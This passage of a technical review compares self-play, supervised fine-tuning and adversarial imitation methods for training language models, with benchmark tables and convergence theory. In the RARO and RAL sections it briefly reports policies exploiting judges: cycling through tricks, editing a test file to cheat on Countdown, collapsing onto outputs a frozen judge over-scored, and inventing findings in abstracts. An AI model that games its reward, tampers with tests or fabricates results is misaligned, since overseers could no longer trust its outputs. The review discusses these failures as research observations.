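T-SPIN scored 1.9 points higher than SFT when both used the same amount of data. T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations also beat SFT with 200,000 by 0.55 points, but only because of IFEval. SFT with 200,000 was slightly better on the other nine benchmarks.

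The larger problem is that the starting model, Zephyr-7B, had already gone through SFT on these UltraChat conversations. The experiment therefore measures how much each method improves a model using data it has already been trained on, not how many demonstrations a model needs to learn a task.

The size of the SFT gain is also suspicious. The GSM8K score rose from 25.85% to 42.25%, and GSM8K and IFEval together account for 95% of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues gave the same starting model one more epoch of SFT on UltraChat, its GSM8K score fell by about a point. Wang and colleagues trained with a plain template that labels the instruction and the response, so some of the SFT gain, like T-SPIN's, may only come from the model adjusting to the prompt format.

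### Starting from a model without chat training

The base version of Mistral-7B is a cleaner test. T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations averaged 43.32% after two rounds, below the 44.17% that SFT reached with the full dataset. It overtook SFT only in the fourth round, with 44.90%. Self-play made up for the missing 150,000 demonstrations, but it needed twice as many rounds as the comparison on Zephyr suggests.

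Wang and colleagues report higher average scores for SPACE than for SFT, with less data. They trained the same base model with SPACE for two rounds on 12,000, 25,000 or 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, and with SFT on 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000. The largest SFT set contains each of the 200,000 examples twice, so it tests the effect of longer training rather than of more demonstrations.

The T-SPIN and SPACE experiments share eight benchmarks and report identical scores for the untrained base model, which allows a rough comparison:

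| Training of base Mistral-7B | Demonstrations | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.6 |
| SFT | 200,000 | 49.6 |
| T-SPIN, two rounds | 50,000 | 48.9 |
| SPACE, two rounds | 50,000 | 50.1 |
| SPACE, five rounds | 50,000 | 50.8 |
| T-SPIN, five rounds | 50,000 | 51.0 |

After two rounds, SPACE is about half a point ahead of SFT trained on four times as much data. That margin is small given how much SPIN's scores differ between the two sets of experiments.

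Wang and colleagues found that SFT gained little between 100,000 and 400,000 examples, so self-play matching SFT's score at 200,000 does not mean that each demonstration became four times as useful. Self-play may instead reach a slightly higher level than SFT does with any amount of this data.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* avoids the problem by training SPACE and SFT on 50,000 UltraChat examples each. Three rounds of SPACE beat SFT by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average across three models.

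### The price in computing time

Self-play replaces some demonstrations with computation. In each round of SPACE, the model generates 50,000 answers and then trains for two epochs on 100,000 answers, half of them its own. Two rounds therefore process 400,000 answers in training, the same number as two epochs of SFT on 200,000 demonstrations. SPACE must also generate 100,000 answers over the two rounds and compute probabilities under the frozen model.

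At the published speeds, two rounds of SPACE take about 8 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Wang and colleagues give no time for SFT, but judging by SPACE's training phase, it would take roughly 5 to 6 hours for 200,000 demonstrations and 1.2 to 1.6 hours for 50,000. SPACE would then take moderately longer than SFT on 200,000 demonstrations, and five to seven times as long as SFT on the same 50,000.

If experts have to write the answers, a few extra hours on eight GPUs cost far less than another 150,000 demonstrations. The extra GPU time is less worthwhile for model-written data like UltraChat, since more of that data would be cheap to produce.

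Results at 50,000 demonstrations may also not hold for much smaller datasets. SPIN did worse than SFT when Shaikh and colleagues used seven texts per author.

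## How do these methods compare with adversarial imitation learning?

Methods without a discriminator became popular partly because adversarial training on text had a poor record. That record comes mostly from small models trained between 2017 and 2020. Since late 2025, researchers have used large language models as discriminators and obtained much better results, especially on tasks where the model has to reason before it answers.

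### The early record, 2017 to 2020

Gradients cannot pass through sampled tokens. This problem leads GAIL to use reinforcement learning, and early generative adversarial networks for text (text GANs) faced it too. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes two workarounds. REINFORCE gives gradients that are correct on average but very noisy. Continuous relaxations such as Gumbel-Softmax replace each sampled token with a smooth approximation, which makes the gradients less noisy but biased. Generators also tended towards mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of output. Most researchers therefore trained the model by maximum likelihood first and used adversarial training only to refine it.

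Adversarial training was meant to remove exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human-written text and generating from the model's own text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) concluded that the complications of adversarial training did more damage than exposure bias, and showed why earlier papers had missed this. In a common test, a small recurrent network with random weights generates the training sentences, so researchers can compute exactly how probable a new sentence is under the true distribution. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

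| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Text GAN based on inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | **4.58** |

Maximum likelihood scores worse than every adversarial method at a temperature of 1, but lowering the temperature makes it score best without further training. However, a model at a temperature near zero repeats the same sentence, so the test gives high scores to models that have lost all their diversity.

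Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of every model to compare quality at equal levels of diversity. They built their own text GAN from the best published ideas and searched 300 configurations, while maximum likelihood got one-sixth as many trials. Maximum likelihood still gave better quality at every level of diversity. They also found that most of the official GAN code was prone to extreme mode collapse. It is unclear whether DFT's gains in mathematics would remain if temperature were controlled in this way.

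Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, tested whether pretrained models would help. Their policy was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and their discriminator was RoBERTa, with 125 million. Putting pretrained models into the older SeqGAN recipe did not work, because training diverged. TextGAIL needed several additions:

- PPO replaced REINFORCE.
- Human-written answers made up 30% of the policy's training batches at first and earned a constant reward.
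- The discriminator compared a human answer and a generated answer to the same prompt instead of judging each alone.

TextGAIL reached a perplexity of 14.9 (lower is better) on CommonGEN, where the model writes a sentence containing three given words. Perplexity rose to 111 without PPO and to 133 without the human-written answers.

Human judges preferred TextGAIL to GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on the two tasks with prompts. On CommonGEN, TextGAIL won 59.6% of comparisons and lost 34.6%. On story endings, it won 60.5% and lost 23.4%. There was no significant difference on image captions and news sentences, which the models wrote without a prompt.

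TextGAIL also provides evidence about discriminators that rely on surface cues. Wu and colleagues separately tested whether the trained discriminator could pick the sensible ending of a story. It was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for choosing the ending to which fine-tuned GPT-2 assigned the higher probability. A discriminator that started from random weights scored 51.2%, close to guessing, so whatever it had learned about generated text did not include which endings made sense. Even with the full method, a newly trained classifier could still identify TextGAIL's output 77% of the time, compared with 94% for output from maximum likelihood training.

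### Is self-play free of the game?

SPIN and GSIL have no discriminator network, but they still contain a discriminator in the form of the policy's log-ratio. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* makes the connection explicit by starting from a game between a reward and a policy:

max over r, min over π: E_data[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r)

Here ψ is a penalty or a limit on the reward. One round has two steps:

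1. Hold the policy at π_t and find the reward r_t that best separates demonstrations from its answers.
2. Find the policy that maximises E_π[r_t] − β · KL(π‖π_t).

GAIL and SPIN are based on the same two-player game, but GAIL uses reinforcement learning for the second step, updating the policy. SPIN avoids this by writing the reward as β · log(π_θ/π_t), which gives the policy update in closed form.

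The choice of ψ determines which distance between the demonstrators and the policy the game measures. Suppose the reward may take any value between −R and R. The best reward is R for answers that demonstrators give more often and −R for answers that the policy gives more often. The game's value is then R · Σ|π_data − π|, which is 2R times the total variation distance. A squared penalty leads to a χ² divergence instead. The paper gives this mapping, which includes SPPO and INPO, two self-play methods for preference labels:

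| Algorithm | Limit or penalty on the reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | A convex penalty that reproduces logistic classification | Jensen–Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | Average of r² | χ² |
| SPIN with a linear loss | Reward between −R and R | Total variation |
| SPIN with the logistic loss | Reward between −R and R | KL |
| SPIF, SPPO, INPO | Average of r² over both kinds of answer | χ² against an even mixture |

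The KL entry for SPIN is doubtful. In the paper's formula, the logistic function acts on the average reward gap for each prompt, so it only rescales the total variation distance. The paper derives KL from a separate analysis of the repeated two-step version. But SPIN's actual loss applies the logistic function to each pair. With no limit on the reward, the lowest possible loss is log 2 minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs in their true order and the same pairs swapped. By this calculation, SPIN is closer to GAIL than the table suggests.

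### What the duality-gap theorem guarantees

The paper also proves that a version of the game converges. Let J(π, r) = E_data[r] − E_π[r], and let π̄ and r̄ be the averages of the policies and rewards over K rounds. The duality gap is

max over r: J(π̄, r), minus min over π: J(π, r̄)

The first term is the largest difference in score between the demonstrators and the average policy under any allowed reward. The second term is never above zero, because π_data scores zero. A small gap therefore means that the average policy and the demonstrators score nearly the same under every allowed reward.

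With suitable settings, the gap is at most a constant times

(D + B) · R² / √K

D is the largest value of KL(π_data‖π) among the policies the model can represent, and B is a similar measure for the rewards. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The theorem assumes realisability for both the set of rewards and the policies. It also covers only the linear version of the game, so it does not apply to SPIN's usual logistic loss.

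For long answers, the bound gives little information about the gap after a realistic number of rounds. The gap can never exceed 4R, so the bound is only informative when it is below 4R. Suppose D = 100 (a third of a nat per token in a 300-token answer) and R = 0.5 (the limit SPIF uses). If the unstated constant is one and B is negligible, the bound falls below 4R only after about 156 rounds, whereas the experiments ran for three to six.

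The paper argues that SPIF's bounded reward gives a tighter guarantee than SPIN's unbounded one. Part of this advantage comes only from the scale of the rewards, since halving every reward halves the gap without improving the policy.

Developers also deploy the model from the last round, while the theorem applies to the average of all rounds, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier three-answer example, exact GSIL rounds at β = 0.5 switch between two policies, about (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.05, 0.18, 0.77). Their average is within 0.07 of the demonstrators' distribution in total variation, but each policy alone is at least 0.27 away.

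Self-play removes the second trained network, the reinforcement learning step and the alternating updates within a round. Each round is an ordinary minimisation on a fixed batch of data. The opponent still changes between rounds, so the objective changes too, but in a few large steps rather than thousands of small ones.

### Adversarial distillation with current models

A separate discriminator takes more compute, but it can be larger than the policy and can learn from new answers at every step. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train a student model on text from a stronger teacher. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's and uses its score as the student's reward.

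The usual alternative is sequence-level distillation, which *SODA* (2026) describes as SFT on the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues report that GAD consistently beat it. Their student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on LMSYS-Chat prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge and the teacher are both OpenAI models, and the student was trained to imitate the teacher, so GPT-4o's scores may overstate how close the student came.

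According to *SODA*, GAD still trains the student by imitation first, with one epoch of SFT, and separately trains the discriminator on pairs of answers before adversarial training starts. The teacher generates its answers only once, because GAD can reuse them throughout training.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies converting the discriminator's scores into policy updates as the main difficulty. GAD uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which weights several sampled answers to each prompt by the same formula as GFT. Dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny, possibly meaningless difference in scores the same effect as a large one. For example, two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 get weights of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.1 and 0.9.

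### Why hidden reasoning favours a separate critic

Density-ratio losses depend on the fact that a language model gives an exact probability for any answer. This stops being true when the model reasons first. If z is the reasoning the model writes before its answer y, then

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that this makes maximum likelihood impractical when the demonstrations contain only final answers. SPIN, GSIL and SPACE have the same problem because their scores contain log π(y|x). A separate critic avoids it by evaluating only the answer.

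A non-adversarial alternative is to sample reasoning z and reward it by log π(y*|x, z), the log-probability of the demonstrated answer y* after that reasoning. By Jensen's inequality, the average reward is a lower bound on log π(y*|x). Cai and colleagues use this method as a baseline, called RL-Logit, and also try a version based on perplexity.

### RARO trains one model in both roles

Cai and colleagues' own method is RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). A single model acts as both policy and critic:

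1. The policy reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. The critic sees this answer next to the expert's, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's answer or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and about 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.
4. GRPO updates the shared weights on both kinds of output together.

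The tie option matters most once the policy is good. Without it, the critic has to guess between two equally good answers, which gives the policy a random reward. A tie is worth 0.55, so declaring one gives the critic a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. In training, about 70% of verdicts became ties.

The table shows results for Countdown, DeepMath and poetry, all as percentages. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle where the model combines four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each generated poem with a published poem on the same theme. The Countdown results come from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other results come from one with 7 billion.

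| Training | Countdown, accuracy | DeepMath, accuracy | Poetry, wins against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | **54.4** | **57.5** | **25.0** |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | |

The iterative DPO baseline is almost the same as SPIN. It starts from the SFT model, samples one answer per question in each round, and treats the expert's answer as the preferred one. This makes it the closest available comparison between self-play and adversarial training, and self-play did badly. It never clearly beat SFT on Countdown or DeepMath, and further rounds often made it worse. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% in the first round to 32.2% in the third. On poetry, GPT-5's quality score for the 1.5-billion-parameter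 model went from 48.6 to 10.3 and then to 29.3. The 3-billion-parameter model was an exception, with a third-round score of 69.8 that nearly matched RARO's 71.9. The learning rate was twice the peak rate Chen and colleagues used for SPIN, which may have contributed to the declines.

However, the comparison changes both the training method and the amount of reasoning. SFT and DPO learned from answers alone, so they didn't train the model to reason before answering, while RARO allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Much of RARO's lead depends on those tokens. On Countdown, SFT scored 40.7% whatever the token limit. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, was level with SFT at 512, and reached 61.3% when the model trained with 2,048 tokens could use 4,096 at test time.

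RL-Logit is a better test of the critic's contribution because it also trains the model's reasoning. It improved on the starting model by 5 points on DeepMath, compared with 13 for RARO, but the model learned almost nothing on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model's probabilities were not informative enough there. A model can therefore learn to reason from final answers without a critic, but using one worked much better than likelihood alone in these experiments.

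RARO's stability depends on several parts working together. Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RARO | **41.3** |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No replay of old answers | 35.4 |

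Removing either the critic's reasoning or the replayed answers erased the method's whole advantage over SFT, which scored 35.7% on the same test. Without reasoning, the critic labeled every comparison a tie, which gave the policy no training signal. When the replayed answers were removed, the critic stopped detecting tricks the policy had used earlier, and the policy cycled through them until training collapsed. Even the full method oscillated on poetry, though its scores rose overall.

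The critic is also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic selected one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Sharing one network keeps the extra computation moderate. A RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a checker, and RARO also needed more steps. The gap with simpler methods such as SFT and DPO is larger. Cai and colleagues trained those two on eight H100 GPUs at every model size, but used 32 for RARO at 7 billion parameters.

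### A judge as the only reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) introduces reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), which uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. The judge receives one answer at a time, without the reasoning behind it, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. GRPO trains the policy, using the probability of A as the reward.

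Bou and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to use the probability as the reward instead of its log-odds. The probability stays between 0 and 1, and with a perfect judge the average reward is Σ π_θ · π_data/(π_θ + π_data). Raising that sum lowers Σ (π_data − π_θ)²/(π_data + π_θ), which is, up to a constant, the divergence on which SPIF is based. In this idealised case, RAL and SPIF have the same objective, but RAL can use a stronger judge, fresh answers and hidden reasoning.

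RAL's main safeguard is a limit on the judge's training. If the judge identifies every generated answer with certainty, they all get a reward near zero, and the policy cannot learn which were better. RAL therefore skips judge updates while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%. After 20 or 50 skipped updates, depending on the task, it trains the judge anyway.

The first three tasks have exact answers, so Bou and colleagues could compare RAL with reinforcement learning from an answer checker. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving a Countdown puzzle by editing a short program, and deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure.

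| Training | Multiplication | Countdown in code | Chemical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5 | 44.9 | **94.5** |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | **94.9** | **87.8** | 81.6 |

RAL with a larger judge matched the checker to within the margins of error on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third, chemistry. However, its runs were longer than the checker's, and each figure is the best that a run reached on the evaluation set. RAL may have done better in chemistry because a checker gives every wrong answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers are wrong. The judge gives wrong formulas different scores, which correlate with the number of wrong atoms.

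SFT beat every other method on chemical formulas, scoring 13 points higher than the best RAL run. The task apparently needs little written reasoning, and in that case copying the answers takes less compute and works better. On multiplication, SFT scored 0.5%, but its model had to give the product immediately, while RAL's policy could work it out first. The score reflects a 0.6-billion-parameter model's limits at mental arithmetic more than the choice of loss. Bou and colleagues did not compare RAL with self-play.

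For Countdown, the judge also had more to work with than "reference samples alone". Its prompt describes what a valid solution looks like, so it had to learn how to apply the rules but not what they were. The prompt also shows whether the policy changed the test file. The references never change it, so the judge can easily spot that form of cheating, which may be why Bou and colleagues saw so little of it. They also used a program to discard incorrect reference solutions before training.

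Adversarial imitation learning requires the policy to generate many answers during training. By step 4,000, when the largest judge overtook the checker on Countdown, the policy had generated about two million answers to 15,000 puzzles, whereas one round of SPACE needs 50,000 answers.

### When a moving reward helps

Another experiment shows why a reward that changes during training can help. Bou and colleagues prompted a model to write research abstracts but did not name a field, while all the reference abstracts were biomedical. One version used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge, which was told that the real abstracts were biomedical and compared each generated abstract with a real one. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which is outside the target field. With a judge that trained alongside the policy, nearly all the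 abstracts became biomedical, and their variety returned to about its original level.

The two judges differed in more than whether they were frozen, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. But it illustrates a weakness of any fixed reward. Once the policy finds outputs that the reward scores too highly, nothing corrects the error. Self-Rewarding PPO and Dense-Path REINFORCE share this weakness because their rewards are also fixed.

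In the last experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from only their titles. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators then saw one real and one generated abstract and tried to identify the generated one, so a perfect imitator would fool them half the time.

| Model | Fooled five language-model judges (%) | Fooled biomedical scientists (%) |
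|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 27 |
| RAL | **35** | **55** |

The untrained model already fooled the scientists 44% of the time, and training raised that rate only modestly. The language-model judges still recognised most of RAL's abstracts. Performance also rose and fell during training, even though Bou and colleagues added replayed answers and a slowly changing average of the judge's weights.

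A model trained to imitate this kind of text may learn to invent findings. The later abstracts included preliminary findings that supported their hypotheses, but a model given only a title has none to report. A judge that rewards resemblance to real proposals also rewards made-up findings that look convincing.

### The families side by side

| Family | Networks trained | Sampling | Known instabilities | Use of demonstrations | Can it learn reasoning that the demonstrations omit? |
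|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and reweighted SFT | One | None | Overfitting; DFT can drop less common answers | Raises the probability of their tokens | No |
| Offline IQ-Learn | One | None | Its reward tracked quality reliably only with online samples | Raises their probability and fits a reward to them | No |
| Self-play and density-ratio losses | One, usually with a frozen copy | One batch per round | Demonstrations can become less likely; small β overshoots; later rounds can decline | Contrasts them with the model's own answers | Not directly, because the loss needs π(y\|x) |
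| Ratio losses on preference data | One, usually with a frozen copy | None during training | Gradient spikes in DDRO; over-optimisation in DPO | Needs answers with good or bad labels | Not directly, for the same reason |
| Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward from SFT | Policy, plus a value network with PPO | Throughout training | Answers grow longer; too much training exploits the reward | Trains the SFT model that supplies the reward | Unclear; the related RL-Logit had mixed results |
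| Adversarial imitation | Policy and judge, or one shared network in RARO | Throughout training | Oscillation, forgetting, and judges that are too weak or too strong | Trains the judge; TextGAIL and GAD also imitate them directly at first | Yes, in arithmetic, mathematics and code |
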